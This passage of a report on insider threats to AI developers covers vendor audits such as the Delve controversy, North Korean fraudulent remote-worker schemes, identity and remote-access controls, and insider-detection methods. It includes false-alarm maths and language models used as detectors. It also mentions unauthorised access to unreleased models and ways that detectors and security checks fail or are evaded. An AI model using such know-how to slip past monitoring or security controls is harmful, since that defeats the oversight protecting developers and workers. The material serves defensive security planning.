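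Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued the reports, and that its ready-made documents were templates for customers to edit. In a later reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said the company was removing some auditors from its network, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that interacted with audits. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign.

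If that is true, it explains how the documents got out, but not whether they reveal fraud. The changes suggest that Delve had real problems with its auditors, but they don't prove that it faked evidence, and the allegations remain unproved in these accounts.

Delve matters to AI developers because of LiteLLM, the software library through which attackers reached Mercor. LiteLLM had used Delve to get the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications advertised on its website, according to a TechCrunch story in StrictlyVC's newsletter *ChatGPT Loses Its Apple Exclusive*. AllMind's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports that LiteLLM then dropped Delve and said it would get new certificates with a competitor's help and hire an independent auditor.

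Some accounts also blame Delve for the breach. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, citing TechCrunch, says that LiteLLM was allegedly breached because of fake credentials from Delve. TechCrunch reported only that LiteLLM used Delve, and that the malicious code came in through other software that LiteLLM relied on. A bad certificate can persuade customers that they needn't check security themselves, but it doesn't let an attacker in, and a sound audit might not have stopped this attack. LiteLLM is also free software that anyone can download, so many of its users had no contract with its makers in which they could ask for better security.

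Other firms also produce weak audits. In May 2026 the AICPA told the accountants who review other accountants' work to look more closely at SOC 2 reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm gives different clients identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, its work does not meet professional standards. Reviewers may now compare about five reports from the same firm, because a single report can look fine on its own. This partly answers Delve's defence that standard frameworks produce similar reports. They do lead to similar headings and wording, but a chatbot company and a payroll company shouldn't have the same risks.

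A developer can use this method when several of its vendors share an auditor. It should also check who signed each report, which dates and workers the report covers, and what exceptions the auditor noted. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a lawyers' commentary, advises that SOC 2 reports "must be interpreted, not simply collected".

### Vendors that work for rivals

A break-in at a shared vendor such as Mercor can expose several competitors' plans at once. NPSA notes that an individual contractor can work for two competitors, one after the other or at the same time, and that a supplier may give one person sensitive access at both. A specialist who writes chemistry problems for two developers can learn what each is trying to improve, and may mention it to the other without meaning harm.

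Developers can ask a shared vendor to store each client's files separately, with separate encryption keys, assign different people to rival projects, and delete material soon after delivery. For the most sensitive projects, they can also require workers to wait before joining a competitor's team, but good specialists will refuse the job unless someone pays them during the wait.

Sharing a vendor has some advantages. A large vendor can afford a better security team than small ones can, and it may notice when a worker removed by one client applies to another client's project. But audits are harder, since the vendor can reasonably object that one client's auditors might see another's secrets. The clients could jointly hire an independent auditor to test the shared systems and give each client a separate report on its own data.

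AI companies also need a way to warn one another. Gekker and colleagues propose a dedicated organisation through which companies could share reports of incidents and near misses, with rules to address worries about competition law and liability. This would be especially useful when companies share a vendor, because a weakness that one client discovers probably affects the others too.

### Outsourcing less or supervising vendors better

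A developer could avoid many of these contract terms by hiring the workers itself. It would then hold their personnel files, hear about departures directly and could question people after an incident. NPSA's concern that contractors may feel less loyal, or less part of the team, is also an argument for hiring them. But employment didn't prevent Ding's theft, and it wouldn't make a rater harder to bribe unless the job also came with better pay, security or supervision.

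Hiring everyone is also impractical. In the invented company, about 8,000 of the 17,500 vendor workers in the lowest tier leave each year. To replace them itself, the company would have to recruit nearly three times its present staff every year. It makes more sense to limit what these workers can see and put the effort into supervising their vendors.

The choice is harder in the sensitive tiers. Of the 100 vendor workers in the invented company's Core tier, 60 are outside evaluators, who would lose their independence if the developer employed them. Another 15 are data-centre technicians, who work for the company that owns the building. The other 25 are engineers from software suppliers, and the developer could reasonably hire its own staff to do some of their work. It could also hire the specialists who test unreleased models on dangerous subjects, since there are fewer of them and the developer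 most needs to know who they are.

For everything else, using fewer vendors may help more than hiring. A security team that can properly audit four vendors a year needs five years to audit 20 vendors, but only two years to audit eight. But each remaining vendor then holds more of the developer's secrets, so a developer that cuts its list should divide sensitive projects among the remaining vendors so that none of them can piece together a whole training method.

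## How can a company know who its remote workers are?

Background checks and access tiers work only if the person using an account is the person the company approved. If a company never meets its workers, an impostor may get a job under somebody else's name, or a genuine worker may use a home computer that the company doesn't control and that the worker shares with family. Identity checks help against impostors, but the home computer needs technical controls.

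### The North Korean hiring schemes

North Korea directs thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that the schemes earn $800 million a year. Most of the money goes to the North Korean government, which uses it to help pay for its weapons programmes. Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that an unidentified US federal agency had also hired one of these workers.

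The best-documented cases are US prosecutions of the workers' helpers. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang of New Jersey managed the American side of a network that used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 US companies. The employers sent laptops to what they believed were the workers' homes. Wang's helpers kept hundreds of these laptops running in their own houses (a setup called a laptop farm), and the workers controlled them from abroad. An employer who checked a laptop's location would have found it in the United States, as expected. In April 2026 a judge sentenced Wang to nine years in prison.

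Cleaning up after a fraudulent remote worker can cost more than the worker's wages. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes a smaller laptop farm that Matthew Knoot ran in Nashville. The companies paid more than $250,000 in wages for work done under the name "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen. Auditing and repairing their systems cost them over $500,000.

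Most of these workers seem to want a salary, but the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that they almost always take data out of the company too, because most of them have to record their screens to account for their working day. Even a worker with no interest in the employer's secrets may therefore be sending recordings of its internal systems to a foreign state.

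### Are AI companies among the targets?

Impostors apply to AI companies. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025), an analysis from the identity-software company Okta, linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 first interviews up to mid-2025, or roughly 50 per identity. At most a tenth of the candidates seem to have reached a further interview, but someone who has 50 first interviews doesn't need a high success rate to be hired.

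Impostors' interviews at AI-focused companies rose markedly from mid-2023. Conant and Tilley think the impostors were probably following the growth in vacancies rather than targeting AI. Their figures don't show that any leading AI developer hired an impostor, because the AI-focused category includes businesses that merely add AI to existing products, and because they were less sure who got past the first interview.

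Wang's case includes the clearest confirmed theft from an AI business. Between January and April 2024, someone abroad used a company laptop to take files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files contained technical data under US export controls.

More recent figures suggest that the problem is growing, although they come from companies that sell protection against it. Endorsed, a start-up that screens job applicants, estimates that 47 percent of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States now match patterns associated with the schemes, up from 11 percent in the third quarter of 2024 (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). A match doesn't prove fraud, and a fairly small group could produce a large share of the applications, because North Korean workers pay freelancers to apply for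 as many openings as they can, according to the FBI.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, also reports a figure of 47 percent, but for the scheme's share of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions" against technology firms. In an interactive intrusion, a person actively operates inside the victim's systems. CrowdStrike attributes more than 58 percent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" to China, so the two percentages must be based on different measures. Neither measures the share of a company's remote workers who are impostors.

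### Why agencies make identity harder to check

An agency that supplies an engineer may have subcontracted the recruitment, so the AI company may be relying on identity checks by a firm it has never dealt with. The FBI (2025) warns that companies that outsource IT work face additional risks because they are removed from the hiring process, and that North Korean workers commonly find jobs through contract IT work.

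Sometimes the staffing agency is part of the fraud. Erick Prince used a company called Taggcar to supply "certified" IT workers to American firms, knowing that the workers were abroad and using false identities. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison in May 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, alleges that a US staffing agency offering AI automation staff to start-ups is another front. McKenzie, an independent researcher, got into the chat channels of a group of North Korean workers, but the allegation is unproven.

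The FBI advises companies to educate their suppliers about the schemes. That helps an honest agency, but it would have made no difference with Prince. A dishonest agency can also sign a strict contract and invent the screening records. The developer should therefore do its own identity check on anyone entering a sensitive access tier, even if it leaves the rest of the screening to the agency.

Consultancy staff often work inside several clients' systems. A client that discovers an impostor among them should tell the consultancy at once, so that it can warn the other clients.

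### Checks before work starts

A document check catches invented people and careless forgeries. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes a case investigated by the security company Huntress, in which two employees at one firm submitted photographs of Chinese identity cards. Both sets of photographs showed the same damage on the back because they were of the same card. Comparing each new document with those already on file takes little effort and wouldn't inconvenience an honest applicant.

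Good forgeries of real people's documents are harder to catch. Wang's network forged driving licences with the workers' own photographs, according to Fortune (2026). The FBI recommends that companies ask for several forms of identification or a US passport, do a live check, or use E-Verify, a government system that compares a new employee's details with official records. The FBI expects these measures to make fraud harder but not impossible.

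Identity checks also exclude some honest people. Many Americans have no passport, and E-Verify cannot verify a data worker who lives and works abroad. A live video check may fail because of a slow connection. Conant and Tilley list slow connections as a warning sign, but they are normal in many places where data vendors recruit. A company should offer another way to prove identity before it rejects someone.

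Filtering applicants by name or background is much worse. The FBI warns that it can block qualified people and harm victims of identity theft. The most common first names in the applications that Endorsed flagged were Sai, Michael, David and Kevin, two of which are shared by its founders, David Head and Kevin Fu. Head told Gerut that applicants shouldn't be treated as suspicious for having one such trait, or even several.

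Meeting the worker in person stops an impostor who can't travel or find a stand-in. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the United States issued with ten other countries in July, asks online work platforms to consider in-person interviews. It also warns that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins, sometimes for face-to-face contact. By October, the FBI had seen these workers pay Americans to provide fingerprints and urine samples. A meeting is therefore much more useful if the company photographs the person who attends and later confirms that the same person is doing the work.

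Travel is a burden for disabled people, carers and anyone who lives far away, so the company should pay for it or arrange a meeting near the worker's home. At an assumed $1,000 per meeting, the invented company from the earlier sections could meet all 950 people in its two most sensitive tiers for $950,000, or less if most of its staff already come to an office. Meeting its 17,500 lowest-tier vendor workers would cost $17.5 million, plus $8 million a year to meet their replacements, so the in-person step makes sense only for sensitive work.

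The FBI advises companies to send laptops and other equipment only to the address on the worker's identity documents, and to ask for more proof if the worker wants them sent elsewhere. This stops someone from diverting a laptop at the last minute, but it doesn't help if a forged document already lists an accomplice's address. Honest workers may also lack a document with their current address, because they moved recently or because they use a US passport, which doesn't show a home address. For sensitive jobs, the worker could collect the laptop at the in-person meeting.

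A new remote worker's account should stay closed until identity checks are complete. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*, reported that some suspected impostors started jobs at companies where any new account could open sensitive files. Giving new accounts access to almost no files reduces the damage if a company hires an impostor.

### Checks after work starts

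A hardware login key is a small device that a worker plugs in or touches when signing in. The better kinds respond only to the genuine website, so someone who steals the worker's password through a fake page still can't get in. Workers in different cities also can't easily share one. The key doesn't show who is touching it, though, and an accomplice who has the laptop may have the key as well. The main risk for honest workers is getting locked out if they lose the key, so the company should issue a spare.

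The company also needs to know that the person it hired is the one doing the work. McKenzie describes a recruit with no technical skills whose job was to speak good English in interviews and client meetings while others did the technical work. The FBI has found North Korean workers passing entire jobs to freelancers in South Asia and West Africa. It recommends keeping images from the interview to compare with the person who appears in later meetings.

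As a simple check, someone who interviewed the worker can occasionally join a video call and ask them to explain a recent piece of work. An impostor's team could prepare for one such call, but keeping up the pretence for months is harder. Honest workers lose some time and privacy, and the rules on collecting images of their faces vary by country. If the company uses face-matching software, a person should review any mismatch before anyone loses access.

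People also buy and sell worker accounts at data vendors, a trade that may have nothing to do with North Korea. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in European accounts on AI-training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. Briefly's *AI training is booming* cites a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts. The main companies forbid such sales and say they have safeguards against them. Most buyers probably just want paid work, but the vendor has vetted only the seller. An identity check at registration can't solve this, so vendors need to repeat the check, preferably without notice.

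Activity patterns can also help a company identify its remote workers. In a healthcare case that Huntress investigated, three workers who presented as Chinese nationals were most active at midnight UTC. That is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang, but also in Tokyo and Seoul, so the hour alone is weak evidence that someone is in North Korea. Conant and Tilley warn that people who secretly hold several jobs can look much like North Korean workers. These people may be breaking an employment contract, but they are not working for a foreign government.

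The last defence is to limit remote administration, the ability to control a computer from somewhere else. Knoot installed remote-control programs on employers' laptops without permission. This is much harder if only the company can install software and the only remote-control program it allows is its own support tool. Helpers can also attach control devices to a laptop, but these may show up in the laptop's records, as they did in one of the Huntress cases. Software developers regularly need new tools and some disabled workers rely on special equipment, so both need a quick way to get exceptions.

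The FBI calls the combination of these layers "identity in depth". If three checks each caught 70 percent of impostors and failed independently, only 2.7 percent would pass all three. In practice, a convincing stand-in might pass the document check, attend the meeting and collect the laptop, so considerably more would get through. A company gains more by adding a check that the same stand-in can't easily pass, such as discussing the work over several months, than by asking for another document.

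If the checks expose an impostor, the company should close the account before confronting the worker. Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* describes cases in which workers, once discovered, held stolen data and code for ransom. The company also needs legal advice, because it may have broken sanctions law by paying the person.

### When the worker is genuine but the computer is not under control

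Even if the chemist from the previous section has passed every identity check and works honestly from home, a child may have installed a game that contains malware, or a flatmate may be able to read the screen. The company has three main ways to reduce these risks.

A company-managed laptop lets the company encrypt the files, install updates, block unknown software and erase the machine if someone steals it. This protects well against infected home computers and lost equipment. But some data still sits on the laptop, and a determined worker can copy it. Laptops are also expensive for people who may stay only three months. At $1,000 each, equipping the invented company's 17,500 lowest-tier workers would cost another $17.5 million.

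With a remote desktop, the files and programs stay on the company's servers and the worker's computer shows only a picture of them. The company can turn off printing, file transfer and copying to the worker's own machine. The technology is similar to the remote-control programs that Knoot installed, but the company runs it and uses it to stop data from leaving. The worker can start within minutes, and the company has no laptop to recover afterwards.

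A remote desktop doesn't stop anyone from photographing or recording the screen. An infected home computer may also capture what the worker sees and types. A phone camera can steal a page of training instructions, though model weights are much too large to steal that way. For sensitive know-how, it is safer to use a remote desktop from a company-managed laptop. Remote desktops slow everything down for honest workers with poor connections.

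When people work on site, guards can check who enters, the company can ban phones, and nobody needs to send a laptop anywhere. But requiring this excludes people who can't move or commute, and on-site workers can still be dishonest. A worker at the vendor TaskUs reportedly photographed Coinbase customers' records despite the vendor's controls. Attendance records can also be wrong. According to a US indictment, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

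### Which work can be remote?

The available figures on North Korean workers don't show whether remote work raises the number of insider incidents overall. Endorsed's percentages cover applications for remote jobs, Okta's researchers counted interviews and CrowdStrike counted intrusions. None compared remote workers with office workers who had the same access. Ending remote work would block most of this fraud, because the fraud depends on employers who never see their workers in person. It would do much less to prevent bribery, carelessness or theft by genuine staff.

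A developer can therefore base its decision for each tier on how much damage someone in it could do from home and how many people the restriction would affect. The following arrangement would suit the invented company.

| Access tier | Can the work be remote? | Minimum arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes | The worker's own computer and an individual login; a remote desktop for confidential instructions |
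| Office | Yes, except for jobs such as cleaning and guarding | A company-managed laptop |
| Preview | Yes | A live identity check, a hardware key, and either a managed laptop or a remote desktop |
| Core | Training code and data systems, yes; unfiltered models, only at an approved site | An in-person identity check; for remote work, a managed laptop, a hardware key and a remote desktop |
| Weights | No | A company-controlled building, with RAND's guarded room for anyone who works directly with the weights |

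The strict rule for the Weights tier affects only 90 people, so asking them to come in is a modest burden. Those who use an interface that limits how much data leaves could work from home with less risk than those who handle the files, but an outsider who took over one of their remote sessions could still misuse the model.

Unfiltered models are the hardest case because some of the people best qualified to test them live far from any AI company. If the chemist lives far away, the developer could arrange a room at a nearby university or an evaluator's office, with a supervised computer and someone to check who uses it. A specialist who can't reach such a room can still write and rate answers for models with their filters on.

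## How are harmful insiders detected, and how many alarms are false?

Identity and background checks will miss some harmful insiders. A company can find them through colleagues' reports, technical logs, personnel records, decoy files and physical searches. All of these also cast suspicion on innocent people, and most work less well on people the company doesn't employ.

### What colleagues notice

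*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a US Defense Department study, examined 83 people convicted of removing the department's material without permission between 1985 and 2017. In 32 of the cases, or almost 40 percent, somebody had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those 32 somebody reported it. Twenty-one of the 83 had told a friend, colleague, relative or online acquaintance what they were doing. Twelve worked for government contractors when they began taking material.

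These numbers don't show how well reporting works. The study covers only people who got caught, relies on public records that are often incomplete, and has no comparison group of harmless employees. If many harmless people also ask odd questions or hold grudges, that behaviour is weak evidence against any one of them. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, made a related objection to a study in which 82 percent of the people who had attacked their employers' computer systems had behaved unusually at work beforehand. That study could include only attackers whom somebody had noticed.

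Colleagues hear things that no log records, such as a boast or a threat. Lang (2022), in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, lists reasons they keep quiet: loyalty, fear of retaliation, worry about costing someone a job, and the belief that somebody else will speak up. Lang also cites a university experiment in which only 20 percent of the people who had said they would report sexual harassment did so, although reporting took one click. A company therefore can't judge its reporting channel by asking people whether they would use it. Lang recommends explaining what happens after a report and making the process non-punitive, so that reporting a struggling colleague can get them help.

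Freelancers who work from home have no colleagues nearby to notice misconduct, but other raters in the same chat group, or the people who check their answers, may notice someone offering an account for sale.

### Logs, records, decoys and searches

Technical logs record what each account did. At SL3, RAND wants software to look for sharp increases in the data leaving a system, unusually long connections and large amounts of model output that isn't readable text. The software should add up each person's activity across sessions, because a patient thief can keep each one small, and activity across all accounts, in case one attacker is using many. Such software is much more likely to detect the theft of model weights than of know-how.

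Personnel records help interpret the logs. Jaros and colleagues found that 20 of the 83 offenders they studied had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion or a refused request for leave, that contributed to the decision to steal. Far more people are passed over for promotion than steal, so a setback alone is no reason to suspect someone.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or system that nobody has a legitimate reason to access. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and raising an alert if anyone opens it. Few employees should know which files are decoys. RAND includes decoys in SL3 but says that their use is controversial and that many experts consider them ineffective. It doesn't give the experts' reasons.

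A decoy catches only people who look for things outside their work. Linwei Ding copied files he could already open as a Google engineer, so he might never have touched a decoy. Curious employees and automated search tools can also trigger false alarms. But a decoy does not require a behavioural history or personnel file, so it works as well for a contractor who started yesterday as for anyone else. The forum group that reached Mythos Preview reportedly guessed where the model was. A fake model at another likely location might have exposed the group on its first wrong guess.

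Physical searches matter because many thieves avoid the network. Among the offenders whose methods Jaros and colleagues could establish, 17 hid material in a container such as a briefcase or gym bag, seven hid it on their bodies, and ten used email or fax. Ten memorised the information and carried nothing out. They recommend random inspections and fewer places where people can print or copy sensitive files. A government commission proposed in 1985 that guards should be able to search all bags, but the Defense Department didn't adopt this, presumably because more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon every day.

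Random searches work best against repeated theft. If guards search one in 20 people as they leave, someone who carries out documents on 20 different days has a 64 percent chance of being searched at least once. But a drive that holds a whole model fits in a pocket, so someone could steal the model in one trip, with only a 5 percent chance of being searched. Searching people also won't find equipment left behind, like the recording device at OpenAI, so under SL3 staff sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, for example monthly.

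### What a company can't see about vendor workers

The developer lacks most of the personnel records for vendor workers and, when they work elsewhere, most of what colleagues and guards might notice.

| Source | What the developer has for a vendor worker | What the vendor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' reports | Reports from its own staff, and from vendor workers if they have a channel | Concerns raised by supervisors and other workers |
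| Technical logs | Activity on the developer's own systems | Activity on the vendor's systems, including copies of the client's files |
| Personnel records | Usually little beyond a name or number | Resignations, discipline and changes of assignment |
| Decoys | The same alerts as for staff | Alerts from decoys among the client's files at the vendor |
| Physical searches | Searches at the developer's own sites | Searches at the vendor's offices; none at a worker's home |

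When the developer's software flags an account, the developer can send the vendor the worker's number and the relevant times. The vendor can then answer a few agreed questions without handing over the whole personnel file: whether the worker had been assigned the task, whether they have given notice, and whether anyone has complained before that they misused data. The vendor should report dismissals, stolen passwords and attempts to bribe workers without waiting to be asked.

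These questions should go to a named security contact at the vendor. A project manager who needs the worker to finish a job has a reason to explain the problem away and may tell the worker about it. A vendor with several clients can also warn them all that someone is offering its workers money, without revealing what any client is working on.

### How software decides that behaviour is unusual

Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, describe two kinds of comparison. Software can compare what people do today with what they did in the past, or with what their peers are doing. A simple version of either is:

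unusualness = (today's amount − normal amount) ÷ normal variation

Suppose an engineer normally opens 20 files a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 5. One day the engineer opens 45. That is (45 − 20) ÷ 5, or 5, standard deviations above the engineer's average, which is very unusual. But if the team is about to release a product, and its members averaged 40 files each that day with a standard deviation of 10, the engineer is only 0.5 standard deviations above the team's average and is probably just busy. Real systems combine many such measures, including websites visited, documents printed and files copied to removable drives.

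Comparing workers with their own past behaviour is less effective when contracts are short. In a test under working conditions, PRODIGAL scored people every week against the previous four weeks. Someone on a three-month contract would spend almost a third of it building up that history, and someone hired for a two-week project would leave before completing it. If a worker starts stealing on the first day, as an impostor might, the software treats theft as normal for that account.

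Irregular hours weaken it too. Suppose a freelancer also opens 20 files a day on average, but does nothing on some days and works through the night on others, so that the standard deviation is 25. Opening 45 files now gives a score of only 1. The company can lower the level at which it raises an alarm, but it will then flag many freelancers whose irregular hours are normal for their work. DCSA (2021) lists working hours that don't fit the job as a warning sign, but a rater paid by the task may have no set hours to compare with.

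Comparing a worker with peers helps little if the peers' schedules are equally irregular. The members of a vendor team may live in different time zones, switch between projects and leave after a few weeks. The software might compare a chemist with a translator only because they work for the same vendor.

When work is assigned as specific tasks, the company can compare a worker's activity with the assignment. A rater who has 40 tasks should open only those tasks and their instructions, but may do so at any hour. Opening another project or model is suspicious even on the first day. This check might well have exposed the vendor workers who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. It won't expose a rater who photographs the tasks they are supposed to see.

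### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if very few people are harmful. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 people are harmful. Its software catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It therefore raises 4 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 4 percent of the people it flags have done anything harmful. In general:

share of alarms that are true = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

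The base rate is the share of people who are harmful, here 1 in 1,000. For half the alarms to be true, the software would have to flag only 0.08 percent of harmless people instead of 2 percent.

A further check of the people flagged can remove most of the false alarms. For example, it might keep 75 percent of the true alarms and only 5 percent of the false ones.

| | Harmful people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
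|---|---|---|---|
| After the software | 4 | About 100 | About 4% |
| After the further check | 3 | 5 | About 38% |

Eight cases are much easier to investigate than 104, but the company finds only three of the five harmful people, so total detection falls from 80 to 60 percent. The calculation also assumes that the further check is independent, meaning it doesn't make the same mistakes as the software. A different program reading the same logs probably isn't independent, because both may flag someone for working at night. A manager who knows the person was moved to an urgent project has new information.

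Alarms about contractors are less likely to be right if the software has less data on them. Suppose one of 1,000 contractors is harmful, and the software has only a 40 percent chance of detecting that person, while its false-alarm rate is still 2 percent. The company gets about 20 false alarms and has a 40 percent chance of getting the one true alarm, so on average about 2 percent of its alarms are true. That is about half the share for the 5,000 people above, even though one person in every 1,000 is harmful in both groups.

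The real base rate may be much lower than 1 in 1,000. Lang counts a little over 200 convicted American spies since the Second World War among more than 20 million people with security clearances, or about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the detector that catches 80 percent of insiders would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every true one. Counting undiscovered spies would raise the rate, as would counting ordinary theft and carelessness, which are more common than espionage. Still, the 1 in 1,000 example could easily overstate the share of alarms that are true.

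A company should therefore be selective about whom it monitors this way. The invented developer from the earlier sections has 23,800 staff, contractors and vendor workers. If its software flagged 2 percent of them every month, reviewing the 476 alarms at two hours each would take one person almost six months. Monitoring only the 950 people who can reach the training code, unfiltered models or weights would produce 19 alarms a month, which one person could review in about a week. For everyone else, checking their activity against their assignments is cheaper.

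### What detectors achieve on invented data

Companies rarely publish logs of their own employees, so researchers have mostly tested detectors on simulated logs. They usually use Carnegie Mellon's CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which simulates the logins, emails, web browsing, file use and connected devices of an organisation with a few malicious employees. Some detectors appear to perform very well on it. In its survey of earlier work, *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one with 97 percent precision, meaning that 97 percent of its alarms were true.

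The same detector would have lower precision in a company with fewer harmful people or actions. Accuracy, another popular measure, is even less informative. The detector in the 5,000-person example classifies 98 percent of people correctly, although 96 percent of its alarms are false. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 percent accurate. A more useful measure is how many insiders investigators would find in the time they have. One method in the same survey found 60 percent of malicious insiders with an investigation budget of 0.1 percent.

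The CERT data are also simpler than real life. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, notes that they contain no team-chat messages, no attacks that trick employees and no thefts spread over several carefully separated steps. The data also never change, so researchers can keep adjusting their methods to the same invented company. Flynt has a competing dataset to promote, but cites another group's finding that existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.99 on CERT data and 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulation written with language models. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful cases found, and a perfect score is 1. ChimeraLog is invented too, so the detectors may score below 0.83 in a real company.

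### A trial with real employees

The most informative test was of a system called PRODIGAL, as part of ADAMS, a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Image-based Insider Threat Detection via Geometric Transformation* (2021) identifies PRODIGAL as an engineering outcome of DARPA's work on insiders. Goldberg and colleagues tested it on 16 months of anonymised computer activity from about 5,500 real users at an organisation they don't name. Each user produced roughly 1,000 recorded events per working day. A separate red team added 54 fictitious thefts, frauds and acts of sabotage to the real users' records, and the researchers didn't know in advance what these were or when they occurred.

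PRODIGAL combined dozens of detectors and ranked each day of each user's activity by how suspicious it looked. Its monthly AUC ranged from about 0.75 to 0.93. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The combination usually did better than detectors designed for a particular crime, which is encouraging because a company can't predict every method of theft.

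However, an AUC of 0.85 means that about 15 percent of ordinary days rank above a typical harmful day. The trial covered about 150,000 user-days a month, so an analyst might have to read more than 20,000 of them, in ranked order, to reach that day. But an analyst needs only one good lead per case. In October 2012 the red team invented two groups of three employees who were stealing material to start their own businesses. PRODIGAL's best detector that month ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th. An analyst using it could have found both within minutes or hours, but nobody could have known in advance which detector would do best.

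The trial could not measure the true false-alarm rate, because nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 real users were also doing something harmful. It also did not report results for contractors separately. It is still better evidence than a high score on the CERT data, because it combined real working habits with hidden red-team cases.

### Language models as detectors

Language models can read chat messages and emails as well as numerical logs, and can explain in plain words why they flagged someone. Flynt tested ten of them on 51 simulated days at an invented company. All ten identified both the disgruntled employee and the malicious one. During a quiet period before any misconduct began, eight of the models each flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, or about 2 percent. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of the 48, too many to be useful in practice.

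The test also included an employee called Chris, whose account the malicious insider took over after a phone call. The insider signed in from an unfamiliar device on a home connection while Chris kept working normally. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight still flagged Chris as suspicious. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 identified Chris as the victim. A company that acted on the majority's verdict would have punished Chris instead of helping. However, the test covered only one simulated company, and newer models may avoid this mistake.

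A third employee put a password in some shared code, and the models' main review process missed it because it passed on only cases with at least two warning signs. That rule cuts false alarms but overlooks someone who makes one serious mistake, so Flynt's system had a separate scan for exposed passwords.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with GPT-4o on invented logs in which 1 percent of the messages pointed to an insider threat. Claude was more accurate and raised fewer false alarms. But Claude had written the logs, which may have made them easier for it to interpret.

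Li and colleagues built a system called RedChronos for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Several language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious, and the votes of models that did better in earlier tests count for more. The company's security team now reviews about 90 percent fewer logs by hand. That figure doesn't show how many harmful acts the system misses, and people are less likely to discover those now that they read fewer logs. Voting also helps only if the models make different mistakes. In Flynt's test, a simple vote would have gone against Chris by eight to two.

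Investigators should check the records before relying on a model's explanation of its own alarm. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested such explanations on small models trained with CERT data. When the researchers repeated one experiment from three random starting points, the result held up in only one of the three runs.

### What to do with an alarm

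Suppose the freelance chemist usually opens ten task instructions, but the chemist's account opens 300 at three in the morning. Because so many alarms are false, the investigator should first look for an innocent explanation. The vendor may have moved the chemist to a new project, or the software may have counted every reload of a single page.

The investigator also needs to save the relevant logs before anyone can alter them. In one US government case, a network administrator sabotaged a system and edited the logs to implicate a supervisor. The supervisor protested their innocence but was put on leave. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that companies store records of sensitive activity in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

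If the vendor can't explain the activity, someone should find out whether the chemist was using the account. They should call a number already on file, since an intruder may be reading the chemist's email.

How much access the company should suspend in the meantime depends on the possible damage. If someone has downloaded 300 task instructions, blocking further downloads for a day may be enough. If someone tries to copy model weights, the company should cut off all their access immediately and ask questions afterwards. A freelancer may earn nothing while their account is suspended, so the company should pay for the lost time if the alarm was false.

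Lang recommends that a team with specialists in personnel, security and psychology assess cases without presuming guilt. Someone who seems drunk may have low blood sugar, and someone who opens files outside their job may be trying to learn how the company works. The team should quickly refer urgent threats to security or the police, offer support to people who are struggling, and clear those who pose no threat. If the case involves a vendor's worker, the team also needs the vendor's security contact.

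The team should keep a record of its decisions so that it can connect related cases, but it shouldn't count alarms that it has already explained as evidence. A freelancer who works at night may set off the same alarm every week, and the tenth false alarm is no stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the first. It is better to correct the normal hours set for that person in the software. The team can count false alarms from the record, but the company needs staged tests to estimate how many harmful acts raised no alarm.

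## What limits do privacy, employment law and whistleblowing set?

Employment and privacy law make insider-threat programmes harder to run because a company can't supervise, monitor and question contractors as freely as its own staff. Close control can make the company the contractors' legal employer, and privacy law may stop a vendor from passing on what it knows about them. The programme also has to allow for people who disclose information because they have seen something dangerous.

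### When control makes a company the employer

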